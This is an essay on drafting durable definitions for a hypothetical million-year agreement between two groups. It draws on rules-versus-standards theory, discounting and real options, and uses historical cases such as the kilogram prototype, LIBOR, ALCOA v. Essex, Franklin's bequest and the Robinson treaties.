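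Even the slowest of these rates could mean dozens of replacements in a million years. Replacement alone would not make a definition inaccurate, since a scholar can still read a contract in a dead language, but the Settlers and the Wardens cannot assume that anybody will understand "wild" by ordinary usage. They would need to tie its meaning to something that changes more slowly than speech, just as the payment term is measured in seconds.

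More detailed constitutions have tended to last longer, which seems at first to contradict the idea that detail ages badly. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found this pattern in constitutions written since 1789, which they estimated typically last about 19 years. Hammons (1999), in *Was James Madison Wrong?*, found the same among American state constitutions, contrary to the long-held view that a constitution should be short and leave policy to later legislatures.

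Ease of amendment probably explains some of this. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend. A detailed constitution can lose one provision after another while the document stays in force, and Montana's much-amended speed law has survived in the same way. In both cases the procedure for changing the text survives, but the signatories of a million-year agreement may have to do without one.

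This is probably not the whole explanation, though. Fon and Parisi point out that civil codes are hard to amend because changing one article can upset many others, and yet the German code of 1900 has kept much of its structure and content despite its 442 provisions on property. Groups could also take more trouble over an arrangement's details because they already expect it to last, rather than the details making it last. None of these texts was truly impossible to amend, so they are weak evidence that a detailed and unamendable definition would last.

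### The break-even over a million years

In the invented example that broke even at 400 acts, a rule cost 1,000 more to draft than a standard and saved 2.5 per act in advice and disputes. If the question a definition answers comes up ten times a century, the definition must stay accurate for 4,000 years to recover that extra cost. Something with a 4.2 percent chance of failing each year lasts 24 years on average. A definition that stayed accurate for only 24 years would be used two or three times and recover about 6 of the 1,000.

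If nobody can amend the definition, it continues to apply after it has gone out of date. Let

- u be the number of uses per year,
- g the saving per use (c + pe in Kaplow's inequality),
- k the extra cost of drafting,
- T the life of the agreement in years,
- L the number of years for which the definition is accurate,
- w the extra loss per use after that, compared with what an interpreter would have achieved under a standard.

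While it is accurate, the definition saves u·g·L. Afterwards each use still saves g but loses w, which adds u(g − w)(T − L). The rule wins if

u·g·L + u(g − w)(T − L) > k.

Dividing by uT and rearranging gives

w(1 − L/T) < g − k/(uT).

The left side is m from the earlier inequality, the average loss per act. Ten uses a century for a million years make 100,000 uses, so k/(uT) is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. The right side is therefore 2.49, barely less than the full saving of 2.5.

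| Years for which the definition is accurate | Largest loss per use afterwards at which the rule still wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.49 |
| 4,000 | 2.50 |
| 100,000 | 2.77 |
| 500,000 | 4.98 |
| 900,000 | 24.9 |

In a million-year agreement, a definition that stays accurate for 4,000 years is hardly better than one that stays accurate for 100, because both are out of date for more than 99 percent of the time. Unless the signatories can find a definition that stays accurate for a large part of the agreement, they should worry less about when it will fail than about how much damage it will do afterwards.

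An outdated territory term may do little damage. A galaxy moving at 300 kilometers per second, a thousandth of the speed of light, travels 1,000 light-years in a million years, which is about 1 percent of the width of the Milky Way. An interpreter who had only the positions in Schedule A could still tell which galaxy was which. The Wardens can estimate this much better from physics than from any study of court citations. For the conduct term, L may be short and w may be enormous, since one outdated criterion could permit a trillion suffering minds or forbid a trillion happy ones.

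Amending the text helps less when a question rarely comes up. If each revision costs another 1,000, a new definition still has to last 4,000 years to be worth writing. A definition that went out of date after 500 years would save only 125 in that time, so the parties would do better with a standard. If the question came up every year, as it does under the payment term, a revision would only have to last 400 years.

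Revising a definition costs more than the drafting alone. Shavell (2008) argues that changing a rule brings a smaller net benefit when people have already spent money complying with it, so legal rules should be more stable than they would otherwise need to be. If the Settlers have built ten thousand power stations with meters designed around the old definition of captured energy, a better definition has to be worth more than the cost of rebuilding the meters. Some definitions are therefore worth keeping even when nobody would choose them today. The same reasoning applies when an interpreter wants to change the accepted reading of an intent-based clause.

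### What discounting does

The calculations above give a loss in the year 900,000 the same weight as a loss next year, whereas most cost-benefit analysis gives later losses less weight. A discount rate of 3 percent a year divides a loss by 1.03 for each year until it occurs. Over 1,000 years, that means dividing it by 1.03^1,000, or about seven trillion.

At that rate, ten savings of 2.5 per century are worth a total of about 8 today, even if they continue forever, so it isn't worth spending 1,000 on drafting to get them. Delaying the work also makes it look cheap, because spending 1,000 on a definition in a hundred years has a present cost of only 52.

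Discounting hides the harm from bad definitions just as effectively. Suppose a definition fails after 1,000 years and then destroys a billion units of value every year, forever. At 3 percent, the present value of that loss is less than 0.005 units, so a drafter would not give up a hundredth of a unit today to prevent it. About 95 percent of the weight in such a calculation falls on the first century, so a drafter who relies on it is in effect writing a hundred-year contract.

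Signatories who want the agreement to last a million years presumably don't think this way. Many would say that suffering is equally bad whenever it happens. They could still invest the money instead of spending it on drafting, but they can't treat a dispute as unimportant just because it is distant, which would be the simplest reason to leave hard questions to their successors.

### Whether to wait

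Another reason for postponing a decision doesn't depend on discounting. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) compares a new law to an investment in a productive asset. Lawmakers cannot recover the cost of a law that turns out badly, they are often unsure how useful it will be, and they can usually delay it. Economists call the freedom to delay such an investment a real option. Passing the law now gives up that option, so a law can be worth postponing even when its benefits exceed its costs.

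For example, suppose a definition costs 1,000 to draft and is equally likely to be worth 4,000 or nothing. Drafting it today has an expected gain of 1,000. If research will show in fifty years which it is, the signatories can wait and pay for the definition only if it is worth having. Suppose they would lose 200 in benefits by waiting in that case. The expected gain from waiting is half of (4,000 − 200 − 1,000), or 1,400, which is 400 more than the gain from drafting today, even without discounting.

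Patient signatories have an even stronger reason to wait for information, because fifty years is only 0.005 percent of a million years. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* lists the conditions under which that earlier model favours delay: the cost of lawmaking is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising, and its immediate benefits are small. The conduct term might meet the first three conditions if research on minds progresses. The fourth is doubtful because the Settlers could create a great many minds in fifty years.

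Fagan and Khan add another drawback of delay. In their model, a government announces when it will take a protective measure, and citizens then decide how much to invest in making it work. The later the date, the less they invest. For example, people will not move to the area behind a planned sea wall if they expect the flood to come first. Similarly, the Settlers have little reason to develop minds that would meet a strict definition of suffering if the definition is not due for another thousand years.

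Parties can sign an agreement before they define all its terms. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treat imprecision as a form of flexibility and find that precision increases the value of waiting. A later version of the paper recommends shorter delays for less precise laws. Signing early matters if the chance to make a deal disappears once one side knows that it is winning. The signatories could divide the galaxies now, under an exact schedule, and leave the definition of "suffering" open until they know more.

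But they would need a way to settle the question later, and the two groups may disagree about when they know enough. The option to delay is always worth having for a single investor, who can ignore it. *The option to wait in collective decisions* (2008) finds that a society that decides by vote may be better off without that option.

A power to decide later also changes what people do in the meantime. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini, Immordino and colleagues, 2012) compares a law fixed before an invention with one that lawmakers choose after seeing it. Lenient regulation encourages research, but lawmakers are tempted to regulate strictly once the invention exists. Firms expect this and do less research than they should. In the model, the fixed law works better in the early stages of a technology, when this temptation is strong because new products do a lot of harm relative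 to their benefits. The flexible law works better in the intermediate stages, when the right rules for the old and new technologies differ most. For a mature technology, the two laws work equally well.

The same model gives a reason to doubt any estimate of L that treats change as beyond the signatories' control. A legislator who can write only one law has an incentive to pick one that makes the future easier to predict, either by discouraging research or by encouraging so much that the new technology is almost certain to arrive. The signatories could do this too. If Schedule B allowed only kinds of mind that exist on the day of signing, it would stay accurate for as long as everybody obeyed it, but the Settlers would give up every better kind of life that anyone might have invented in the next million years.

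## Draft a fixed definition and see how it fails

How long a definition lasts depends heavily on its anchor, the thing outside the text that gives the definition its meaning. The payment term in the invented agreement uses seconds, which are defined by the behaviour of an atom. If the Settlers had instead promised energy worth a certain amount "at the market price", the term would have failed as soon as there was no market.

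### What a definition can refer to

| Anchor | Example | What speaks for it over a very long time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant of nature | A year of 31,557,600 seconds | Anyone with good instruments can find it again, in any galaxy | Few of the things people care about have a constant that measures them |
| A physical object | The metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram | People can use it whatever scientific theories they hold | It wears, gets dirty or goes missing |
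| A list of cases | The galaxies in Schedule A | An interpreter only has to look up the answer | It omits whatever the drafters had never heard of |
| An index or formula | A price that rises with a published index | It adjusts without anybody having to agree on the adjustment | It adjusts only in the ways the drafters expected |
| An institution | Whatever interest rate a central bank publishes | Living people can adapt it | It lasts no longer than the institution |
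| A sum of money | A limit of 60 pounds on a loan | Anyone can apply it without expert help | Inflation erodes it |

A fixed sum of money is the easiest standard to write into an agreement, but the worst to leave unadjusted. At 2 percent inflation, it loses half its value in 35 years, and after 1,000 years it buys about one 400-millionth of what it did originally. Even 150 years is long enough for the loss to matter. The annuity under two Canadian treaties of 1850, for example, stayed at four dollars a person for well over a century after 1875.

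Constants of nature should outlast any agreement, and regulators have already used physical units for a radiation limit meant to apply for a million years. But suffering and wildness can't be measured with physical constants, so to define terms like those, the drafter has to use one of the other anchors, each of which can fail in a different way.

### The kilogram in the vault

From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one cylinder of platinum and iridium, about 39 millimeters in height and diameter. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept it in a vault near Paris. Opening the vault took three keys, held by the bureau's director, the president of its supervisory committee, and the French national archives (Davis, 2003, *The SI unit of mass*).

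The cylinder had replaced two earlier standards. The kilogram was first defined as the mass of a liter of water, and a platinum cylinder made in the 1790s was supposed to match that. Later measurements showed that a liter of water is about 28 milligrams lighter than a kilogram. The 1790s cylinder also lost about 0.43 milligrams in the 58 years before 1939.

In 1927 Charles-Édouard Guillaume, who then ran the bureau, extrapolated from the measurements so far that the new definition would be stable to one part in 100 million for 10,000 years. Twelve years later, a comparison with the cylinder's official copies gave the first hint that it might have lost some tens of micrograms. A fuller check in 1988–1992 showed that most of the copies had gained about 50 micrograms relative to the cylinder in a century, five times the change Guillaume had allowed for over 10,000 years.

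Nobody could prove that the cylinder had changed. Its mass was one kilogram by definition, so if it lost a few atoms, the mass of everything else, measured in kilograms, increased. The only way to detect a problem was to compare the cylinder with its copies, and that could not show which of them had changed. Davis notes that nobody had found a plausible mechanism for either a loss in the original or a steady gain in the copies.

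This simple rule also needed interpretation. A freshly cleaned cylinder picks up one or two micrograms of dirt a month at first, so its mass depends on when it was last washed. A century after the definition came into force, the supervising committee decided that the definition meant the cylinder's mass just after cleaning by the bureau's own method, which uses a chamois leather soaked in solvent and then steam.

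A recheck in 2014 made the diagnosis less clear. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that the official copies had changed in mass by an average of only one microgram relative to the original since the previous check, so the earlier trend had not continued. But the bureau's working standards had all lost mass, and the kilogram it was using in practice was off by 35 micrograms. The error arose in the chain of comparisons between the original and its users. The Wardens could have the same trouble if every copy of Schedule A came from one faulty copy while the original was safe in an archive.

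Repairing the definition took 80 years from the first suspicion of a problem. A resolution of the General Conference on Weights and Measures, CGPM (2018), abolished the old definition from 20 May 2019 and fixed the value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Laboratories can now measure a kilogram by comparing an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on that constant. The old cylinder's mass now has to be measured, like that of any other object.

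Even the new definition, which is based on a constant, needs an institution for now to settle disagreements, because the best laboratories get slightly different answers. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) reports the result of the latest comparison, among ten institutes. From 1 March 2026, laboratories are to use an agreed value that differs by 12 micrograms from the one they inherited from the cylinder and has an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

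Drafters can avoid some of this by using ratios. The Settlers owe 1 percent of the energy they capture, so if their meters read 3 percent too high for both captured and delivered energy, the errors cancel. If they owed a fixed number of joules, the amount they delivered would be wrong by the full 3 percent.

### The interest rate that lost its market

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow money without collateral. Its administrators asked more than a dozen banks what they would pay to borrow dollars and four other currencies for various periods. The Congressional Research Service's *The LIBOR Transition* dates daily publication to 1986. Lenders then wrote the rate into other contracts. A company might owe "LIBOR plus 2 percent" and would pay more when banks' own borrowing became more expensive. At one point, an estimated $400 trillion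 of contracts referred to LIBOR, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

The first public sign of trouble was misconduct. Regulators in several countries began investigating banks over LIBOR in 2009, and findings against Barclays followed in 2012, according to the official notes to Britain's *Critical Benchmarks (References And Administrators’ Liability) Act 2021*. Supervision improved, but the deeper problem was that banks had largely stopped doing the kind of borrowing from each other that LIBOR was meant to measure.

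Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator responsible for LIBOR, gave an extreme example in *The future of LIBOR* (2017). For one combination of currency and borrowing period, around a dozen banks helped to produce a rate every business day, but together they made only fifteen potentially qualifying transactions in all of 2016, or about one for every seventeen published rates. The banks relied on "expert judgement" for the rest.

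Someone who read only the contracts would not have noticed anything wrong, because LIBOR was still published every morning. The rate had also become a poor fit for many of its users. Bailey pointed out that a company with a mortgage or a loan gains nothing from paying more when banks become less creditworthy, and that people mostly used LIBOR because others did.

In the same speech he announced that the banks would support the rate only until the end of 2021. Most of the banks and authorities he consulted thought four or five years would be enough to move new business elsewhere, but that amending all the old contracts would be extremely difficult even in a longer period. Many of those contracts had no workable fallback. Some had fallbacks that depended on LIBOR itself or required someone to phone banks for quotes. Such clauses could cover a day when the rate wasn't published, but they couldn't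 work once the market had gone.

Bailey saw two possible repairs, changing the rate named in each contract or changing what "LIBOR" meant. The United States changed the rate in contracts that lacked a usable fallback and were practically impossible to amend. Paul, Weiss' *An Overview of Federal LIBOR Legislation* (2022) describes how a law signed in March 2022 replaced LIBOR in these contracts with a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve, based on the cost of overnight loans secured by government bonds. Because secured overnight lending is less risky than the lending LIBOR measured, the law also added a margin to the new rate, phasing the margin in over a year for consumer loans.

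The parties had not agreed to the new rate, and some might have sued. U.S. Code's *LIBOR contracts* therefore declares the substitute a "commercially substantial equivalent" to LIBOR and bars anyone from treating the change as a breach or using it to escape a contract. It also cancels the circular fallbacks. Parties could keep their own arrangements if their contract named an independent replacement rate or if they had agreed in writing to stay outside the law.

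Britain's *Critical Benchmarks* Act took the other approach. Contracts continued to refer to LIBOR, but the Act extended that reference to include the rate in whatever form the regulator had given it. This "synthetic" LIBOR was temporary, and the last of it ended on 30 September 2024.

Both repairs depended on a legislature with power over everyone who had signed. The Settlers and the Wardens will have no legislature above them, so they would have to write the equivalent of the American law into their agreement. At the least, each anchor that could disappear needs a fallback that does not depend on that anchor.

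### The price index that missed an oil shock

An index can also keep measuring exactly what it always did but stop serving the purpose for which the parties chose it. *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980), decided by a federal court in Pennsylvania, concerned a 1967 contract. The Aluminum Company of America (ALCOA) had agreed to turn Essex's alumina, a refined ore, into aluminum at a plant in Indiana until the end of 1983. Essex could extend the contract to the end of 1988.

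The price started at 15 cents a pound and had four parts:

- 5 cents that varied with an index of construction costs
- 3 cents that varied with ALCOA's wage costs at the plant
- 3 cents that varied with the government's wholesale price index for industrial goods
- 4 cents that did not vary

The wholesale index represented ALCOA's non-labour production costs. ALCOA received 3 × I/I₀ cents for those costs, where I₀ was the index at the start and I was its later value. Both companies had checked how the indices behaved in the past and found them satisfactory. ALCOA had also consulted Alan Greenspan, who later ran the Federal Reserve.

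Electricity was the largest of these costs but only one of many influences on the general index. From 1973, oil prices and pollution controls drove up ALCOA's electricity bills much faster than the index rose. Suppose that costs which really did start at 3 cents a pound rise fourfold while the index only doubles. ALCOA then spends 12 cents and receives 6, and the 6-cent gap is larger than the entire fixed part of the price. By the time of the trial, ALCOA expected to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the contract.

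Checking the past record had not helped. Energy prices and other prices had moved roughly together in those years, so the parties could not learn from the record what would happen when they separated. The parties had also protected only Essex against a failure of the formula, by capping the price at 65 percent of a published market price for aluminum without setting a floor for ALCOA.

The court rewrote the price so that ALCOA would make a profit of at least one cent a pound, unless that pushed the price above Essex's ceiling. The companies settled while an appeal was pending, and other courts have rarely been willing to rewrite a price in this way. It would be risky to sign a long agreement in the hope that an interpreter will do so.

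The 1 percent in the invented agreement's payment term has the same weakness. The Wardens need energy to guard their regions, and the Settlers' total energy capture only approximates that need. If guarding comes to require a hundred times as much energy while the Settlers' energy capture stays the same, the Wardens will receive every payment on time and still lose their wilderness. A floor and a ceiling on the payment would limit the damage to either side, but the signatories would have to choose both numbers in advance.

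### The loans that ran out of borrowers

Benjamin Franklin tried to set up a very long arrangement in a 1789 codicil to his will. He left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5 percent interest to young married tradesmen. Borrowers had to be under 25, have served an apprenticeship in the town, and have two respectable citizens guarantee the debt. They could borrow 15 to 60 pounds and had to repay a tenth of the principal each year.

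Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to 131,000 pounds in a hundred years. The town would then spend 100,000 pounds on public works and lend out the other 31,000 for a second century, growing it to 4,061,000 pounds. The arithmetic is right, since money at 5 percent multiplies about 131 times in a century. But the forecast holds only if the whole fund is always on loan and every borrower pays.

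| | Franklin's projection for each fund | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | £131,000 (about $640,000 at the exchange rate of the time) | about $391,000 | about $90,000 |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 (roughly $7 million at 1990 exchange rates) | about $4.5 million | about $2 million |

In the first century, Boston's fund grew by about 4.5 percent a year and Philadelphia's by about 3 percent. The early sign of trouble was a shortage of applicants. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships or set up on their own, and those who did needed more than 60 pounds. Hardly anybody still fitted the codicil's exact description of a borrower.

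Boston's managers invested idle money with an insurance company, which partly explains why that fund grew faster. The city later used its share of the first payout, with matching money from the industrialist Andrew Carnegie, to found a technical school. In the second century, Philadelphia's trustees lent to home buyers. These uses were arguably close to Franklin's aim of helping young people without capital get started. Trustees, city officials and courts made them possible by departing from his description of a borrower, whereas a machine enforcing the codicil to the letter would have kept offering 60 pounds to married apprentices.

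A category in the invented agreement can also become empty. If the Settlers stop capturing starlight and get all their power by dropping matter into black holes, 1 percent of the energy they capture from stars will be zero.

### Days, years and seconds

"Day" and "year" also change, though units of time look safer than any of these anchors. Tides slow the Earth's rotation, and ancient eclipse records imply that the day has been lengthening by about 1.8 thousandths of a second per century. At that rate, a day a million years from now would be 18 seconds longer than it is today.

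Over the million years, days would be on average 9 seconds longer than at the start. Across about 365 million days, that adds up to 3.3 billion seconds, or 104 years. If the Settlers paid once every 365.25 rotations of the Earth, they would make about 104 fewer payments than if they paid every 31,557,600 seconds.

The drafter also has to choose which year to count. The invented agreement uses a year of 365.25 days of 86,400 seconds each. The average year in the modern calendar is 365.2425 days, which is 648 seconds shorter. Over a million years, the difference adds up to about 20 payments.

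Counting seconds avoids both problems because the second no longer depends on the Earth. People once defined it as a fraction of a day. The CGPM resolution now defines it by a frequency of the caesium 133 atom, fixed at 9,192,631,770 cycles per second, so anyone who can isolate caesium can recover the unit.

Even then, the agreement has to specify whose clock to use. According to relativity, a moving clock runs slow as measured by someone who is not moving with it. If the Settlers and the Wardens live in galaxies that pass each other at 300 kilometers per second, each group will correctly calculate that the other's clock falls behind by about half a year in a million years. The disagreement amounts to less than one payment, and a sentence naming the Wardens' clock would remove it.

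### Searching the text for gaps

A party that wants to avoid an obligation can look for weaknesses in the text that defines it, and if the text is fixed, the party can keep looking for as long as it is in force. Such a search is deliberate, whereas nobody changed oil prices or caused the decline of apprenticeship to defeat a contract.

Suppose an agreement has one gap worth exploiting, so obscure that the chance of anybody finding it is one in 100,000 each year. Over a thirty-year contract, the chance that somebody finds it is about 0.03 percent. Over a million years, that chance rises to about 99.995 percent (1 − 0.99999^1,000,000). A drafter could reasonably ignore such a gap in a commercial lease, but in a million-year agreement has to assume that somebody will find it.

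The reward for finding the gap is also larger. If the gap saves the Settlers one unit a year and they find it in year 100,000, it is worth 900,000 units to them over the rest of the agreement, provided nobody can amend the text. That could justify a large search.

The payment term has several obvious gaps. The Settlers owe a share of the energy they capture "from stars", so they might dismantle a star, burn its hydrogen in their own reactors, and argue that they owe nothing. They might also transfer their power stations to a new society that never signed the agreement. The drafter could respond by covering energy from any source and binding anyone who acquires a station from the Settlers. But each repair adds words, such as "acquires", that somebody can also search for loopholes.

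A broader measure may work better than a longer list. Nearly all the energy a society uses ends up as waste heat, whatever its source, so the signatories could set the payment at 1 percent of the heat that leaves the regions outside the Wardens' control. This would deliberately charge the Settlers for some heat they didn't produce, such as heat from stars they never touched. They might accept this in exchange for a lower percentage, and the Wardens would have far fewer boundaries to worry about.

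Defenders of fixed definitions can reply that a known gap is at least predictable. If the Wardens realize before signing that the term will miss half of the Settlers' energy, they can ask for 2 percent instead of 1. The Settlers can build reactors without fear that an interpreter will later decide this violated the spirit of the deal. If the term were left open, parties would still seek an advantage, but they would look for persuasive arguments instead of gaps. A group that knows its own costs better than the interpreter does could exaggerate them.

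This is a good reply, but it covers only the gaps that both sides can see at signing. The Wardens cannot charge for a gap that the Settlers will discover in 300,000 years. Over such a period, most of the gaps that matter will probably be ones that neither side foresaw, because the signatories will have closed or priced the obvious ones.

Kaplow's separation of detail from timing also applies to circumvention. A legislature can close a loophole by adding a distinction, without handing the whole question to a judge. A standard prevents a dodge only if people expect the interpreter to recognize it as one. If interpreters read "enough energy to keep the Wardens' regions wild" as whatever the Settlers supplied last year, the standard is as easy to get around as a crude rule. In ordinary law, the legislature can add its distinction after it has seen the dodge, but the signatories of an unamendable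 agreement have to anticipate it.

### Testing the territory term

These failures suggest questions to ask of any draft definition. Several of them reveal a flaw even in the territory term, which looks like the safest of the three. That term lists the Wardens' galaxies by their positions on the day of signing and leaves the rest to the Settlers.

1. *Can people find the anchor again on their own?* Not as the term stands. Nobody can see where a galaxy is on the day of signing. Even Andromeda's light takes millions of years to arrive, so astronomers see every galaxy where it used to be. The schedule should give positions as seen from Earth on that day. It should also record how the galaxies lie relative to one another, so that an interpreter who has lost the original coordinate system can still match the map to the sky.

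2. *Would anybody notice an error?* The kilogram's official copies made it possible to suspect a problem, and copies of Schedule A would do the same if each group kept several and compared them directly with the original from time to time.

3. *Can a party change what the definition refers to?* Nobody can easily move a galaxy, but the Settlers might remove stars or gas from one and claim that this material no longer belonged to it. The schedule should assign the matter in each galaxy as well as the galaxy.

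4. *What happens if the category gains or loses members?* Galaxies merge. If a galaxy of the Wardens merges with one of the Settlers', the schedule gives the result to both. The drafter can prevent nearly all such cases by assigning whole groups of galaxies that gravity holds together, since galaxies rarely merge with anything outside their own group. This would also deal with faint galaxies missing from the catalogue. As drafted, these all go to the Settlers, even the ones that orbit a galaxy belonging to the Wardens.

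5. *Does the anchor still serve its purpose in conditions that nobody has seen?* The Wardens want wilderness, and control of a galaxy is only a means to it. If the Settlers worked out how to disturb a galaxy from outside, the Wardens could keep everything in Schedule A and still lose what they signed for. A better list would not help, so the agreement needs a separate term about interference.

6. *What would a hostile reader do with the text?* "Control" is the weakest word in it. The Settlers could send machines to mine a galaxy and insist that the Wardens still controlled it. A ban on entering a listed galaxy, or taking matter or energy from it, without its owner's permission would be harder to evade.

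7. *What applies if the anchor fails?* The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If the surviving copies of Schedule A disagree about a group of galaxies, for example, it could go to whoever controls the nearest group on which the copies agree.

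## Draft an intent-based clause and see how it fails

ALCOA's price formula and Franklin's loan fund failed because their drafters could not see far enough ahead. An intent-based clause lets an interpreter consider new conditions after they arise. But "intent" can refer to several things, and an interpreter told only to follow the parties' intentions will have to choose among them.

### Four ways to refer to intent

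| Form | Wording in the invented agreement | What the interpreter has to find out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | "Enough energy to keep the Wardens' regions wild" | What serves that purpose now | The purpose becomes impossible, or somebody achieves it |
| A general word that grows with usage | "A mind that suffers", in whatever sense people use the word at the time | What people now mean by the word | Usage moves away from what the signatories cared about |
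| A discretion coupled with a duty | "The Settlers shall raise the payment from time to time if they can afford to" | Whether the Settlers considered the question honestly | The Settlers never consider it |
| The signatories' own judgement | "As the signatories would have judged had they understood the case" | What people long dead would have thought | An interpreter can attribute almost any view to them |

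The four forms can give different answers to the same question. Suppose better machines let the Wardens guard their regions with a tenth of the energy they once needed. Under the stated purpose, the payment falls by 90 percent. Under the discretion, it stays the same, because the Settlers have only a duty to consider increases. Under the signatories' judgement, it falls if they saw it purely as covering the energy needed for guarding, but not if the Wardens also accepted it as compensation for the galaxies they gave up.

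### Whose understanding applies

Kaplow points out that an interpreter can apply a standard using present understandings or those of the people who wrote it. A standard therefore does not automatically stay up to date, and the drafter has to specify which understandings to use.

This matters a lot for the conduct term. As late as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that newborns could hardly feel pain. Research in that decade helped change the practice. If a hospital's founders had pledged in 1950 that no patient would suffer when its doctors could safely prevent it, they might have said at the time that the pledge had no bearing on surgery for newborns. They would have been wrong about babies, but they would have meant roughly what people mean today by "suffer". Most readers would probably say the pledge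 covered babies all along.

An interpreter can read an old word in at least three ways: using the signatories' concept and their beliefs about the facts, using their concept with current knowledge, or using the current concept with current knowledge. Two hypothetical events show how these readings differ. In the first, researchers discover that a type of program everyone thought unfeeling has unpleasant experiences. In the second, nobody discovers anything, but people gradually start to call every frustrated wish "suffering".

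| Reading of "suffers" | May the Settlers make the program? | May they make minds with frustrated wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories' concept and beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Signatories' concept, current knowledge | No | Yes |
| Current concept and knowledge | No | No |

The conduct term in the invented agreement depends on what the signatories would have judged "had they understood the case", which points to the middle reading. That seems a sensible choice for people who care about suffering itself, since neither group would want its own ignorance to decide the outcome. But the Settlers bear the risk of discoveries, and may have to shut down a trillion programs they had come to depend on.

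The middle reading becomes hard to apply when science changes the concept. Some patients who take morphine report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. Suppose that what the signatories called suffering turns out to be two processes, an unpleasant feeling and an urge to escape it, which nearly always occurred together in the animals they knew. Engineers then build minds that have only one. The signatories' concept doesn't settle whether these minds suffer, because the signatories never had to choose between the two processes. What they would have chosen may depend on how somebody explained the discovery to them.

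The phrase "had they understood" is also dangerously open-ended. An interpreter could say that a Warden who understood enough philosophy would have stopped valuing wilderness, and then ignore everything the Wardens wanted. The Settlers and the Wardens also may not have shared one view of suffering. If the term forbids any mind that *either* group would have thought was suffering, it protects more minds, but the Settlers have to give up more kinds of life.

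A more careful version might read:

> Neither group may create a mind that suffers. "Suffers" means what both groups meant by it at signing, as the decided cases in Schedule C illustrate. The interpreter applies that meaning using the best knowledge available when the mind was created, and may correct the signatories' mistakes of fact but not their values. If, according to that knowledge, what the signatories called suffering has several distinct parts, each part counts as suffering.

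The phrase "when the mind was created" prevents the interpreter from punishing the Settlers over a discovery made later. The last sentence is a fixed rule for a case that the signatories could not describe in any detail. Schedule C could contain a few hundred real and imaginary minds with both groups' verdict on each, which would give an interpreter more guidance than a general statement of purpose. The signatories might also hope to leave preserved minds for interpreters to consult.

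This version can still fail because interpreters have to separate mistakes of fact from differences in values, and the two are hard to tell apart in a sentence like "a mind without a body cannot really suffer". An interpreter who wanted a certain result could classify the sentence as whichever one led to it.

### When a word grows

If the drafter doesn't choose between old and new meanings, an interpreter will. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had to do this in 2009 for an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River, which forms part of their border, but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate there "con objetos de comercio".

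By the time of the case, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists on the river. Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade" and that in any case people in 1858 would have taken commerce to mean trade in goods. The court held that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce" and that commerce had come to include services such as carrying passengers. Tourist boats could therefore use the river, but police boats on official duty could not, because policing is not commerce even in this broader sense.

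The court justified a modern meaning by appealing to the parties' intentions in 1858. It said that people who put a generic word into a treaty with no end date must have known that the word's meaning would probably change, so it presumed that they intended the treaty to follow the change. Two judges agreed about the tourists but would have relied instead on how the two countries had behaved on the river in recent years.

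Almost every important word in the invented agreement would meet the court's two conditions, because "wild", "mind" and "control" are all generic and the agreement has no end date. An interpreter who followed the court would let the meanings of all these words change over time unless the text ruled this out.

When a word's meaning broadens like this, value can move from one party to the other. Nicaragua had to accept more kinds of traffic on its river and received nothing extra. The Wardens could lose far more. If "wild" weakened as "wilderness" has on Earth, it might eventually describe a galaxy with a Settler resort around every hundredth star. The drafter can mark the words whose meanings are supposed to broaden. In the payment term, the Wardens might let "energy" cover sources discovered later but tie "wild" to its meaning on the day of signing.

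### The annuity that was supposed to rise

The third form, a discretion coupled with a duty, has been tested for more than 170 years. In 1850 the Anishinaabe of the northern shores of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded over 100,000 square kilometers to the British Crown in two treaties named after the Crown's negotiator, William Benjamin Robinson. The Supreme Court of Canada recounts this history in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

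For decades the Crown had paid for such land with a fixed annuity of about $10 a person, whatever the land's size or value. Robinson had much less to offer, because the colony was in financial crisis and officials thought the territory was poor. Shingwaukonse, the chief who led the Huron delegation, asked more than once for $10 a person, and Robinson refused each time. The Huron treaty promised £600 a year to 1,422 people, or about $1.70 each, and the Superior treaty promised £500 a year to 1,240 people, or about $1.60 each.

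Robinson added a clause found in no earlier treaty. If the territory ever produced enough for the government to pay more "without incurring loss", the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time". A proviso limited each person's payment to one pound a year, then worth about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

A clause like this helps two sides sign an agreement when they disagree about the future. If the land was as barren as the officials believed, the promise would cost the Crown nothing, and if it was rich, the Anishinaabe would share in the proceeds. A fixed sum would have required one side to concede.

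The territory later produced revenue from mines, timber, hydroelectric power and land sales. In 1875, after years of demands from the chiefs, Canada raised the annuity to $4 and has not raised it since. Canada, Ontario and Quebec disputed who owed the arrears from before 1875, and the Crown did not start paying them until 1903.

#### What the court decided

The Superior First Nations sued in 2001 and the Huron First Nations in 2014. By the time the case reached the highest court, Canada and Ontario admitted they had long been in breach. The judges still had to decide what the promise meant, and in particular what the $4 was for.

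The trial judge thought that $4 limited only the money paid to each individual, and that the Crown also owed the communities as a whole an uncapped "fair share" of its net revenue from the land. She rejected Ontario's suggestion to imply a term linking the annuity to inflation, because the parties had already written a clause to deal with changing conditions. The five judges of the Ontario Court of Appeal then wrote four sets of reasons, with different majorities on different questions.

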